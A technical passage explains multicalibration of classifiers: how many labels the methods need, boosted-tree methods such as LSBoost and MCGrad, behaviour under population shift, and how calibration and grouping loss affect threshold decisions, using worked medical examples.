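Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a general guarantee that also accounts for tolerance and rounding. For any set of classifiers, there is an α-multicalibrated score whose squared distance to q is less than 6α above that of the best classifier in the set. With α = 0.05, that margin is 0.3. A constant score of 0.5 never has a squared distance above 0.25, so the guarantee has no practical value at that tolerance. The step-by-step argument is more useful for judging a correction on real data.

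### Interactions that single attributes miss

In the disease example, each attribute changes the average rate, which gives the algorithm a gap to correct. Some patterns create no such gap. Suppose two drugs each work alone but cancel each other out when taken together. Patients who take exactly one recover with probability 0.8, and those who take neither or both recover with probability 0.2. Each of the four combinations contains a quarter of the patients.

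A constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on all patients, on those taking the first drug and on those taking the second, so the multicalibration algorithm leaves it unchanged. Half the patients taking the first drug also take the second, so their average rate is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5, and the same holds for the second drug. Yet every patient's true probability is 0.3 away from the score, so the grouping loss is 0.09 and the Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.16 for a score equal to the true probability.

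Adding one group is enough to fix this. If the collection also contains the patients who take both drugs, the algorithm moves them to 0.2. Among patients taking the first drug, only those who don't take the second still score 0.5, so the algorithm moves them to 0.8. It does the same for patients who take only the second drug. Only the patients who take neither drug are left at 0.5, and they move to 0.2. Each of the four shifts removes 0.0225, for a total of 0.09.

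The same obstacle exists with more attributes. Suppose the outcome rate is 0.8 for patients who have an odd number of k attributes and 0.2 for the rest, with all combinations equally common. A constant prediction of 0.5 is then multicalibrated on every group defined by fewer than k of the attributes. Outcomes probably rarely follow this pattern exactly, but weaker interactions can leave part of the grouping loss uncorrected for the same reason.

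Crossing all the groups to form a partition would avoid the problem, but the number of combinations doubles with every group. Ten groups give up to 1,024 combinations, or 15,360 cells with 15 score bins. If m(1 − m) averages 0.17, the sampling error from that many cells is about 2,600/N, so reducing it to 0.005 would take about 520,000 labels. By contrast, only 200 groups specify one or two of ten yes-or-no attributes. Using these groups would catch every interaction between two attributes but miss those that appear only when three or more combine.

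### How many labels multicalibration needs

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave the first bound. Let γ be the share of cases in the smallest group. Their algorithm needs on the order of

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 γ^1.5)

labels. With 100 groups, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, this is about 46 million, before a constant factor that the bound does not specify. Taking fresh labels for every shift would have required log(number of groups)/(α⁶γ⁶), or about 4.6 trillion. For multiaccuracy they need only about log(number of groups)/(α²γ), which is 4,600 here, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The high price of multicalibration is also a practical problem. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, warn that the original algorithm overfits easily.

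*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) showed that about 1/ε³ labels are necessary and sufficient, apart from logarithmic factors, to bring the largest calibration error of any group below ε. A group's calibration error is again the sum over its cells of mass times absolute gap. The result assumes independent draws from one population and a number of groups that grows no faster than some fixed power of 1/ε.

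The exponent 3 comes from the same trade-off as in histogram binning, between sampling noise and the error from merging scores. With n labels, the best number of score levels is about n^(1/3), which gives a total error of about n^(−1/3), so reaching error ε takes about 1/ε³ labels. Overall calibration needs fewer labels because a learner can avoid the trade-off by predicting the average outcome for everyone, which takes only about 1/ε² labels to estimate.

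With the right groups, low multicalibration error can ensure low grouping loss. The proof of the lower bound uses about 1/ε different inputs, whose true probabilities rise from one to the next, and a small collection of groups. In this example, the error of any multicalibrated score relative to the true probability is at most a logarithmic factor larger than its multicalibration error.

The error in these rates weights each group's average gap by the group's share of the cases, so a group with 10% of the cases can have an average gap of 0.1 and contribute only 0.01. The 2017 definition instead requires accuracy relative to each group's own size. To guarantee an average gap of 0.01 inside that group, ε would have to be 0.001, which takes 1,000 times as many labels as ε = 0.01.

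The best algorithms before 2026 reached the 1/ε³ rate only with randomised scores, which means that they draw each score from a distribution that depends on the input. Two identical patients could then get different scores. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, show with a small example why one cannot simply fix the random draws. Two inputs are equally common, and the label is always 0 for one and always 1 for the other. A randomised classifier gives the first input 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second. It is perfectly calibrated, but any fixed assignment of 1/3 or 2/3 to each input has a calibration error of at least 1/6. (Even the calibrated version has a grouping loss of 2/9, because cases with true probabilities of 0 and 1 share each score.)

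Noarov and Roth solve this by using what the data show about each input. If an input appears often in the calibration set, its label average gives a narrow confidence interval, and the algorithm may only choose scores near that interval. Rare inputs have wide intervals, but fixing their draws does little harm because each has little mass. The resulting scores are fixed, and the number of labels needed is about

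(1/ε + log(number of groups)) / ε²,

again apart from logarithmic factors. The number of groups has little influence. At ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 9,800 labels for 100 groups and 11,700 for 10,000 groups.

When there are only a few groups, crossing them takes fewer labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* notes that predicting the average outcome in each combination of groups needs about 2^k/ε² labels for k groups. At ε = 0.05, this is about 6,400 labels for four groups and 12,800 for five, while Noarov and Roth's formula gives about 8,600 for either. At ten groups, crossing needs about 410,000. Crossing also captures every interaction between the groups. However, this version ignores the classifier's score, and including the score would multiply the number of cells. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) describes the same construction for cases that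 arrive one at a time and notes that it fails if group membership depends on the score.

Lu and colleagues found that calibrated multiaccuracy is less demanding than multicalibration. The table gives the rates for a moderate number of groups, omitting constants and logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

| Requirement | Labels | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
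| Overall calibration | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised scores | 1/ε^(5/2) | 320 | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | 1/ε^(8/3) | 460 | 220,000 |
| Multicalibration, optimal | 1/ε³ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Multicalibration, 2017 algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 10 million | 100 trillion |

These are worst-case rates. A classifier that is already nearly multicalibrated needs few corrections, and a useful improvement may require far fewer labels.

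### Groups too numerous to list

Noarov and Roth's algorithm keeps a weight for every group, which is impossible if the collection consists of, for example, all small decision trees. An alternative is to use a learning method to search for a badly calibrated group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as "weak agnostic learning", the task of finding a rule with some correlation to the labels whenever the collection contains one that correlates well. This is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning methods often do well at it, and boosted decision trees are a natural choice.

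Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, asked how many labels such a search needs. The algorithm can access the collection of groups only through an empirical risk minimisation (ERM) oracle, which receives cases with positive and negative weights and returns the group that best separates positive from negative weights. If each weight is the label minus the score, the oracle returns a group whose scores are too low relative to everyone else's.

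Okoroafor's algorithm needs about d/ε³ labels, where d is the VC dimension of the collection, a measure of its flexibility equal to the largest number of cases that the groups can divide in every possible way. With unlimited computing power, about 1/ε³ + d/ε² labels would be enough. For d = 20 and ε = 0.05, these formulas give 160,000 and 16,000 labels. Okoroafor also proved that any algorithm making a reasonable number of calls to the oracle needs about d/ε³ labels, up to logarithmic factors, when d is between about 1/ε and a fixed power of 1/ε. The proof covers only algorithms that treat the oracle as a black box, so a method that exploits the structure of a particular collection could do better.

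Earlier algorithms of this kind needed at least 1/ε⁷ labels, so the improvement is large. But the new one makes about d/ε⁶ calls to the oracle, which is more than a billion in the same example, and each call fits a model to data. The result therefore shows what is possible with a given number of labels, but a practical method would need far fewer calls.

Swap multicalibration is a stricter requirement that allows a different group at each score level. GLAR does something close to this when it fits a new tree in every score bin. Swap multicalibration needs about d/ε³ labels even with unlimited computing power, because the search for a badly calibrated group starts over at each level.

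Swap multicalibration is easier to check, however. An auditor can estimate the swap error of a finished classifier with m score levels using 2m calls to the oracle, by searching each level separately for the group with the largest gap in either direction. For ordinary multicalibration, the auditor must find a single group with the largest total error across all levels, and the classifier's scores for that group may be too high at some levels and too low at others. Okoroafor's exact method tries every combination of directions, which takes 2^m calls. For 20 levels, that is about a million calls instead of 40. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can even approximate the ordinary error closely for every collection of groups. If the groups are few enough to list, an auditor can avoid this difficulty by computing each group's calibration error directly.

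## Multicalibration with boosted decision trees

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues corrects one cell at a time, and someone must list the groups and set the score levels beforehand. A decision tree can instead learn a partition from the labels, with its leaves as the cells. If it receives both the score and the features of each case, it can split on either, so each leaf is a range of scores within a region of the input space.

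### How leaves become corrections

Suppose we fit a tree by squared error to the residuals, the differences between label and score. Each leaf outputs the average residual of its cases, which is the gap between their average outcome and average score. Adding this output to the score makes the same kind of shift as the multicalibration algorithm, but in all leaves at once. This shift lowers the Brier score by the sum of mass × gap² over the leaves.

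The next tree fits the remaining residuals. It can divide the cases differently, so its leaves may overlap with those of the first tree, as groups can in multicalibration. Once no tree of the permitted size can lower the error, the average residual is zero in every cell that such a tree can isolate.

Splitting on the score lets the trees correct errors that cancel out within a region. In the earlier example of a classifier that is calibrated and multiaccurate on two regions but not multicalibrated, each region's scores are 0.2 too low at one level and 0.2 too high at the other. The residuals average zero in each region, so a tree that splits only on the region changes nothing. A tree that splits on the score and then on the region has four leaves with outputs of ±0.2, which remove the whole grouping loss of 0.04.

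Most software builds trees greedily, one split at a time. In this example neither first split lowers the error by itself, so a greedy tree finds the pattern only if label noise happens to produce a useful first split. The theorems below assume a learner that finds the best tree or combination of trees, which greedy software only approximates.

### Multicalibration as boosting

Boosting builds an accurate model from many weak ones, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023) linked multicalibration to boosting for squared error. Let H be a collection of functions of the input that contains a·h + b whenever it contains h, such as the set of regression trees. They proved that a score is multicalibrated on H exactly when, at every score level, no function in H predicts the label with lower squared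 error than the score itself.

One direction of the proof shows how large the improvement is. Suppose that among cases with score v, the average of h(x)(Y − v) is α instead of 0. Replacing v with v + ηh(x), where η = α/E[h²], changes the squared error by

−2ηα + η²E[h²] = −α²/E[h²].

Suppose h is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. If the group makes up a share s of these cases and has a gap of δ, then α = sδ and E[h²] = s, so the error falls by sδ², as it does for a single shift of the original algorithm.

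The resulting algorithm, LSBoost, fits a separate regression to the cases at each score level, replaces their scores with the regression's predictions and rounds the results to a grid. It repeats this until a round barely reduces the squared error. For functions with h² ≤ 1 and a tolerance of 0.01 on the average squared violation, the theorem uses a grid of 200 steps and guarantees at most 200 rounds.

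Globus-Harris and colleagues also showed that multicalibration removes all grouping loss if and only if, on every set of cases whose true probabilities vary, some function in H predicts the label better than a constant does. In the example of two drugs that cancel each other out, sums of single-drug effects fail this condition, but trees of depth two meet it, so multicalibration on those trees leaves no grouping loss.

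### A single fit with the score as a feature

LSBoost divides the labels among its score levels. With 9,000 calibration cases and 100 levels, each regression has an average of 90 cases, which is few if there are 50 groups. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, avoid the grid by giving the score to the trees as an ordinary feature. Their method keeps the original score f₀ and adds a sum of trees, chosen to minimise the squared error of

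f₀(x) + t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … .

Each tree has depth two, with one split on the score and one on membership of a listed group. For a score with finitely many values, Jin and colleagues prove that sums of these trees can add any linear function of the group indicators at each score level. One round of LSBoost with linear regressions does the same, but with trees, neighbouring levels can share a split and therefore share labels. In practice, they let both splits use either the score or the groups, and fit the trees with LightGBM, a boosting library.

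Their guarantee depends on a condition called "loss saturation": running the whole procedure again on its own output must lower the squared error by at most a small amount, ε_loss. If rounding the scores to a grid adds ε_round to the squared error, the multicalibration error of the rounded score is at most

√(ε_loss + ε_round).

For a calibrated score spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding to ten levels adds about 0.0008, so the bound is 0.029 even if ε_loss is zero. With 100 levels, the bound is 0.003.

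The condition can fail. Jin and colleagues construct a case with three independent groups, where the true probability includes a term that is γ if a person belongs to an odd number of groups and 0 otherwise. The original score is constant. Trees of depth two cannot represent this three-way pattern, so the first run replaces the term with its average, γ/2. With γ = 0.4, the squared error stays 0.04 above the minimum and the multicalibration error is 0.1. A second run removes both the excess squared error and the multicalibration error. This works because, after the first run, the other terms give each of the eight group combinations a different score, so the trees can isolate any combination by splitting on that score.

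To test the condition on real data, they ran the method twice on six tasks and measured the squared error on test data. The second run never lowered the error by more than 0.0001, which corresponds to a bound of 0.01 before rounding. On skin-lesion images it raised the error from 0.1475 to 0.1492. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the condition concerns the best possible second fit on the whole population, and a second fit to the same limited data may miss an improvement that exists.

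Three of the six tasks used Californian census data, with about 50 groups defined by race, gender, age, education and occupation. The others were estimating age from photographs of faces, recognising a type of skin lesion and detecting toxic comments. The table shows the worst group's smooth calibration error, which measures the gap between scores and outcomes by smoothing over nearby scores instead of binning them. LSBoost and a version of the step-by-step algorithm were each run with six grid sizes between 10 and 100, and the table gives the best result.

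| Task | Original | Multiaccuracy only | Step-by-step | LSBoost | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.291 | 0.169 | 0.239 | 0.144 | 0.089 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| Toxic comments | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Age | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Income amount | 0.155 | 0.057 | 0.125 | 0.072 | 0.044 |
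| Travel time | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.055 | 0.032 |

The single fit was best or nearly best everywhere and had no grid to tune. Its lead on the income classification task is well within the variation between runs (standard deviation 0.026). Simple multiaccuracy beat LSBoost on two of the census tasks.

The Brier score fell from 0.183 to 0.143 on income classification, from 0.226 to 0.148 on skin lesions and from 0.059 to 0.052 on toxic comments. These figures combine calibration loss and grouping loss. The income classifier was a linear model with poorly calibrated scores, and the experiments did not include isotonic regression, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement required the groups.

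### MCGrad

The three-group example suggests running the procedure repeatedly, with the latest score as a feature each time. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, developed this idea at Meta, the company that owns Facebook. The user names protected features, such as age and country, and the trees find the groups. The algorithm works on the log-odds of the score, ln(f/(1 − f)):

1. Set aside part of the labelled data for validation.
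2. Fit boosted trees to the rest by log-loss, using the protected features and the current score, and add their output to the log-odds.
3. Multiply all the log-odds by one number, chosen to minimise the log-loss.
4. Convert the log-odds to a new score and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the log-loss on the validation data no longer falls, then refit on all the labelled data with the best number of rounds.

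The repetition is necessary because each round makes the new residuals average zero in every cell that the trees can define from the old score, whereas multicalibration requires this for cells defined by the new score. The two conditions are the same once the score stops changing.

The multiplication in step 3 compensates for boosting's small steps, which leave the log-odds slightly too close to where they started. Trees need many splits to approximate multiplication by a constant, so without this correction the next round would waste splits on it. If the first round doesn't improve the validation loss, the algorithm returns the original score.

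Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 datasets with between 11,000 and 3.2 million cases, covering census data, bank marketing, credit defaults, mortgages and medical visits. The original classifier was a logistic regression. To measure multicalibration error, they found the score interval in each group where the sum of the labels differs most from the sum of the scores, and divided this difference by the standard deviation expected from chance. The error is the largest of these values across groups. They computed it both for a large set of automatically generated groups and for fewer than 15 listed groups per dataset.

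| Method | Average reduction in error, generated groups | Average reduction, listed groups | Average log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | – | – | 0.414 |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% | 0.410 |
| Step-by-step algorithm | 1.4% | 36% | 0.414 |
| Jin and colleagues | 11.9% | 51% | 0.408 |
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% | 0.375 |

MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 datasets for generated groups, but on only five for listed groups, which the step-by-step algorithm and Jin and colleagues' method took directly as input. The comparison favoured MCGrad in one respect, because Tax and colleagues had tuned its default settings on 35 company datasets, whereas Jin and colleagues' method ran with LightGBM's general defaults.

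The log-loss column shows a large reduction in grouping loss. Isotonic regression removes nearly all calibration loss but lowered the log-loss by only 0.004. MCGrad lowered it by a further 0.035, most of which must therefore come from grouping loss. However, logistic regression cannot represent interactions between features, and MCGrad could use every feature. When MCGrad used only the features that define the listed groups, its average log-loss was 0.406, close to the 0.408 of Jin and colleagues' method, so most of the gain came from the additional features. MCGrad is thus partly acting as a stronger classifier, and the natural alternative is stacking, which trains a new model on the score and the features together.

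Limiting MCGrad to one round more than doubled the multicalibration error on six datasets. With early stopping, MCGrad used between 20 and 35 rounds on four large census tasks. But a round has only 94 small trees, so further rounds add trees as well as an updated score, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Meta also reports results for models in use. In live tests on one of its platforms, MCGrad was significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. On another platform, MCGrad lowered the log-loss of 88.7% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 1.4%. In a later comparison of 65 models, it lowered the log-loss of 80.3%, with a median reduction of 0.9%, but the log-loss rose by at least 1.75% for the worst tenth. Meta examined some of the models that got worse and attributed most of these cases to errors in how engineers had set up the data, such as using training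 and test sets from different populations.

The typical gain in production is much smaller than the 9% reduction in average log-loss on the public datasets. That is plausible if production models have already learned most of the predictive information in the features. All 27 models on the first platform were boosted trees themselves.

### Where repeated boosting ends up

Tax and colleagues showed that the multicalibration error is small once successive scores hardly differ, but they did not show that these differences become small. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved this for the training data in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, provided that each round fits its trees accurately enough. Over T rounds, the smallest change between successive scores and the smallest multicalibration error are both at most proportional to 1/√T, so halving the bound takes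 four times as many rounds. Faster convergence requires learners whose output varies smoothly with the score, and trees with sharp splits do not meet this condition.

After enough rounds, further boosting increases error on new data. Haimovich and colleagues ran 20 rounds on five datasets. Training error kept falling, but test error typically fell and then rose, by up to a third on the smaller datasets. Test error was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 cases, and around round six on the two with more than 20,000. Their theory for log-loss suggests that the number of rounds should grow with the cube root of the number of labels, as the number of score bins does. The theorem assumes smooth learners, so it does not strictly cover ordinary trees.

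Ye and Li (2026) show in *Multicalibration Boosting* that, with unlimited data, the score converges to the lowest-loss predictor that can be reached by adding permitted corrections to the original score. The remaining grouping loss depends on which predictors these corrections cannot reach. If the corrections are constants for a fixed list of groups, more rounds cannot add interactions between the groups. Sums of trees can approximate far more patterns.

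Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, show that the rounded result is multicalibrated if the trees can shift the score by any function in the chosen collection within each of a set of score ranges. If the trees cannot restrict the shift to a score range, the guarantee is only multiaccuracy. The standard analysis needs about 1/ε⁴ labels for an error of ε, and this approach does not necessarily need fewer. It drops the grid from each round, but the more flexible trees need more labels to fit reliably.

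### Use in a different population

A multicalibrated score can remain accurate on average when the mix of cases changes. Let w(x) be how many times more common input x is in the new population than in the old one. If the true probability q(x) has not changed, the average error in the new population is

E[w(x)(f(x) − Y)],

averaged over the old population. Multicalibration makes this average zero if w is a combination of the functions on which the score is multicalibrated. Ye and Li prove a more general bound, in which the error grows with the distance between w and the nearest such combination.

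In the running example, half the patients come from each clinic. Suppose that in a new population 80% come from clinic A, and the distribution of scores within each clinic is unchanged. Then w is 1.6 in A and 0.4 in B. Score-only recalibration outputs 0.3 and 0.7 equally often, an average of 0.5, but only 38% of the new patients are positive. After correction within each clinic, the average output is also 0.38. The same correction works for any mix of the two clinics, even if the mix isn't known in advance.

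The argument fails if q(x) itself changes, for example because a new treatment becomes available. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad can then make scores worse. Its early stopping does not prevent this, because the validation data come from the old population.

### What replaces the number of cells

In a fixed partition, the number of cells controls the balance between residual grouping loss and sampling noise. Several settings jointly control this balance in boosted trees.

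Tree size determines which interactions a correction can capture. MCGrad's default trees have five leaves, so a path from the root to a leaf has at most four splits. Isolating a band of scores takes two splits, which leaves at most two for other features. Deeper trees can find more complicated regions but can also fit more noise.

A minimum leaf size limits the noise in each shift. MCGrad requires at least 160 cases per leaf, and the sum of f(1 − f) over those cases must be at least 20. At a score of 0.5, 80 cases are enough to reach that sum, so the 160-case minimum applies, but at 0.01 a leaf needs about 2,000. Without the second rule, a small leaf of low-scoring cases could contain no positives by chance, and log-loss would then push their scores towards zero.

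The learning rate is the fraction of each estimated gap that a tree corrects. With MCGrad's default of about 0.029, and treating the steps as squared-error steps, 24 trees that all use the same leaf close half its gap, and 94 trees close 94%. Stopping early therefore shrinks the corrections, much like mixing a cell average with its bin average. Suppose a leaf has 160 labels and m(1 − m) = 0.17, so the estimated gap has a variance of 0.0011. Correcting the full estimate then gives an expected squared error of 0.0011, which is worse than making no correction if the true gap is 0.01 (error 0.0001) but better if the true gap is 0.1 (error 0.01).

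In Ye and Li's simulations, the best stopping point depended on the total of all the steps and hardly at all on the size of each step. With more labels, the best stopping point came later. Finer groups and score bins improved calibration within groups but could slightly raise the overall squared error, because they left fewer labels in each cell. Cross-validation chose the stopping point reliably. Rules that monitor a separate validation set did slightly worse, because that set uses up labels.

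These settings give more flexibility than a fixed partition, but the output is harder to interpret. In GLAR, an output of 0.3 means that 30% of the labelled cases in one identifiable cell were positive, and counting the labels in that cell gives an error margin. A boosted score is the sum of hundreds of leaf values, not the positive rate in a single set of labelled cases, so its error margin can't be calculated this way.

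MCGrad's calibration is also only approximate. On the Californian income data, MCGrad reduced the log-loss from 0.464 to 0.386, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.461. But MCGrad hardly changed the expected calibration error (the average gap between scores and outcomes across score bins), which fell from 0.0129 to 0.0120. Isotonic regression reduced it to 0.0052.

Exact calibration may not be a sensible target for a score that takes nearly as many values as there are cases. If half the cases have a true probability of 0 and a score of 0.4999, and the other half have a true probability of 1 and a score of 0.5001, the score is almost perfectly calibrated in any bin that contains both values, but it is off by about 0.5 at each exact value. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that boosting without a final rounding step can leave an arbitrarily large calibration error of this kind.

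Applying histogram binning to the boosted score with fresh labels would provide that rounding and restore the distribution-free guarantee for overall calibration. The guarantee would not extend to the individual groups. Binning would also add a little grouping loss and use labels that could otherwise help train the trees.

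## When lower grouping loss changes a decision

Many users turn a probability into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient. Lowering grouping loss helps them only if it moves some patients' predicted probabilities across the threshold for acting, so the same correction can help with one decision but not another.

### The threshold and the cost of a wrong decision

Let C₀ be the cost of treating a healthy patient and C₁ the cost of not treating a sick one, each compared with the right decision for that patient. For a patient with true probability q, treating costs (1 − q)C₀ on average and not treating costs qC₁. Treating is therefore at least as good when q ≥ t, where

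t = C₀ / (C₀ + C₁).

If a missed case costs four times as much as a needless treatment, the threshold t is 0.2. If the two errors cost the same, t is 0.5, the threshold for maximizing accuracy. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that with two classes the costs affect the best decision only through t.

The two expected costs differ by qC₁ − (1 − q)C₀ = (C₀ + C₁)(q − t). A wrong decision therefore costs (C₀ + C₁)|q − t| more than the right one, which is very little near the threshold. The regret of a decision rule is its average excess cost compared with a decision-maker who knows every true probability. The figures below are in units of C₀ + C₁. If a needless treatment costs €400 and a missed case €600, then t = 0.4 and a regret of 0.05 means €50 per patient.

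### Calibration regret and grouping regret

A rule that uses only the score has to make the same decision for all patients with the same score. The average of q − t over patients with score p is c(p) − t, so the rule should treat them exactly when c(p) ≥ t. The best score-only rule therefore recalibrates the scores and applies the threshold t. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved this in 2025 and used it to split the regret into two parts.

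Calibration regret is the loss from applying t to the original scores instead of the recalibrated ones. At score p it equals |c(p) − t| if p and c(p) are on opposite sides of t, and 0 otherwise. Grouping regret is the loss that remains after recalibration. It comes from patients whose true probability q is on the opposite side of t from c(p), each of whom adds |q − t|.

In the running example with t = 0.4, the hospital treats everyone under the original scores of 0.4 and 0.8, because it treats any patient whose score is at least t. Recalibration moves the lower score to 0.3, so the hospital stops treating those patients. That is right for region A, where the true probability is 0.1, but wrong for region B, where it is 0.5.

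| Output, with t = 0.4 | Regret at the lower score | Regret at the higher score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Recalibrated, 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Recalibrated by cell | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the lower score, 0.10 of the regret is calibration regret and 0.05 is grouping regret.

At t = 0.5, the original scores are still miscalibrated, but they lead to the same decisions as the recalibrated ones, so the calibration regret is 0. The grouping regret is also 0, because every patient whose true probability isn't exactly 0.5 gets the right decision, and for the others both decisions have the same expected loss. The grouping loss of 0.04 therefore doesn't make this hospital's decisions any worse.

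### Moving the threshold

The hospital could also keep the original scores and change the threshold. If the calibration curve never decreases, c(p) ≥ t for all scores at or above some cutoff, and using that cutoff as the threshold gives the same decisions as recalibration. In the running example with t = 0.4, any threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.8 works. Elkan recommended changing the threshold for naive Bayes classifiers, which usually rank cases well despite their overconfidence.

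Moving the threshold doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because the hospital needs the calibration curve to find the new threshold. It can also fail if the curve decreases. If 70% of cases with score 0.4 are positive but only 30% of cases with score 0.8 are, a user with t = 0.5 should act on the lower score and not on the higher one, which no single threshold can achieve.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a classifier with one fixed threshold needs to be calibrated only at that threshold, since the order of the scores settles every other case. Its other scores can be badly wrong, which becomes a problem when misclassification costs change. Calibration regret is zero at every possible threshold only if the classifier is fully calibrated, because whenever a score p differs from its calibrated value c(p), a threshold halfway between them produces regret.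 For the original score of 0.4, whose calibrated value is 0.3, the regret at a threshold of 0.35 is 0.05 per case.

### Bounds on the grouping regret

Calibration regret has an exact formula, but the grouping loss at a score does not determine the grouping regret. The regret depends on how the true probabilities are distributed around t, and the grouping loss is only their variance. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derived lower and upper bounds on the regret by finding the distributions that minimize and maximize it for a given mean c(p) and variance GL(p).

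For the lower bound, suppose c < t, so nobody with this score gets treatment. The regret is the average of q − t over the patients with q above t, counting 0 for the others. For every patient, q(q − t) is no larger than this contribution, because q is at most 1 and the product is zero or negative when q is below t. The average of q² is GL + c², so averaging both sides gives

grouping regret ≥ GL − c(t − c).

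If c ≥ t, the same argument applied to the patients who should not get treatment gives the bound GL − (1 − c)(c − t). In both cases, if the expression is negative, the bound is 0.

The subtracted term is the largest variance that can exist without any regret. With c = 0.3 and t = 0.4, it is 0.03. The variance reaches 0.03 without regret if a quarter of the patients have a true probability of 0 and the rest have 0.4, because nobody is then above the threshold. A grouping loss of 0.04 exceeds 0.03 by 0.01, so some patients must be above the threshold and the regret is at least 0.01.

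The upper bound uses the average distance between q and t. If nobody gets treatment, the regret is half of the amount by which this average distance exceeds |c − t|, and the same holds if everybody does. The average distance cannot be larger than the square root of the average squared distance, which is GL + (c − t)². Hence

grouping regret ≤ ½ × ( √(GL + (c − t)²) − |c − t| ).

With c = 0.3, t = 0.4 and GL = 0.04, the bound is ½ × (√0.05 − 0.1) = 0.062. The regret reaches the bound when all true probabilities are equally far from t. In this example, that happens if 28% of the patients are at 0.62 and 72% are at 0.18. Such a distribution always exists for t = 0.5, but for other thresholds one of the two values may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and the maximum regret is then lower than the bound.

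The table gives the bounds and the actual regret for patients with a recalibrated score of 0.3, half of whom have a true probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.5.

| Threshold t | Decision | Lower bound | Actual regret | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | treat | 0 | 0 | 0.041 |
| 0.2 | treat | 0 | 0.05 | 0.062 |
| 0.3 | treat | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | don't treat | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.062 |
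| 0.5 | don't treat | 0 | 0 | 0.041 |
| 0.6 | don't treat | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |

### Scores near the threshold and far from it

Grouping loss matters most when the calibrated score is close to the threshold. At c(p) = t, the lower and upper bounds on regret become GL and ½√GL, so any grouping loss causes regret. For example, a grouping loss of 0.01 causes a regret between 0.01 and 0.05.

Far from the threshold, the upper bound on regret from grouping loss is at most GL/(4|c − t|). For a grouping loss of 0.04 and a distance of 0.5, the regret cannot exceed 0.02, because few true probabilities can be on the other side of t. Regret from miscalibration is |c(p) − t|, which grows with the distance, but it occurs only if the original score is on the wrong side of t, and so off by at least that distance. Large calibration regret therefore comes from badly miscalibrated scores, and recalibration removes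 it.

A classifier's total regret depends on how many cases fall near the threshold. A screening programme with a threshold of t = 0.05 may lose little from grouping loss among patients with scores around 0.6, even if their true probabilities vary widely.

If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average grouping regret is half the grouping loss. For a single patient with calibrated score c, the regret is |q − t| for thresholds between c and q and 0 elsewhere, so its average over all thresholds is (c − q)²/2. In the table, the regret rises from 0 at t = 0.1 to 0.10 at t = 0.3 and falls back to 0 at t = 0.5, forming a triangle with area 0.02. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) uses the same relation to build loss functions that give more weight to the thresholds a user expects to face. The Brier score suits a user who has no idea which threshold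 will apply, but it can mislead one who does know because it weights all thresholds equally.

### Decisions after recalibrating within regions

If the cell averages are known exactly, thresholding GLAR's output at t never gives worse decisions than thresholding the recalibrated scores at t, and refining the partition never makes decisions worse. The gain comes only from cells whose average is on the opposite side of t from their score bin's average. Each such cell contributes its share of the cases times the distance between its average and t.

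The correction is equivalent to applying a separate threshold, t − (f_P(x) − f(x)), to the uncorrected score in each cell. In the running example with t = 0.4 and recalibrated scores, the threshold is 0.6 at clinic A and 0.2 at clinic B. The hospital can therefore keep the model unchanged and set a different cut-off at each clinic.

When the averages are estimated, the correction can also turn right decisions into wrong ones. Suppose t = 0.4 and a cell has a true rate of 0.3. With 12 labels, there is a 28% chance that five or more are positive, which puts the estimate above the threshold. The wrong decision has a regret of 0.1, so the expected regret is about 0.03. In a cell with a true rate of 0.39, the same error would be more likely, but its regret would be only 0.01.

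### Choosing a correction

Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding whether and how to correct a classifier. It is meant for large or regulated models, for which trying every correction would be impractical.

1. Set t from the costs of the two errors, and estimate the calibration regret and the grouping regret of the current decisions.
2. If both are close to zero, keep the classifier. If its decisions are still not good enough, look for more informative features, because the remaining errors come from the irreducible loss.
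3. If most of the regret is calibration regret, recalibrate using only the score.
4. If grouping regret is large, consider a stronger method, such as GLAR, stacking or fine-tuning the model.
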